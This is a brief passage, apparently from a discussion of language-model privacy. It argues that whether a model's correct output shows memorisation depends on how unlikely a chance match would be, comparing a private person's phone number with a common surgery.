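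That reasoning works for a song but is hard to apply to most personal data. If a model gave the correct ten-digit phone number for a private person, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. But if it correctly stated that Daniel Reyes had had his gallbladder removed, the match might be a coincidence, because the operation is common.
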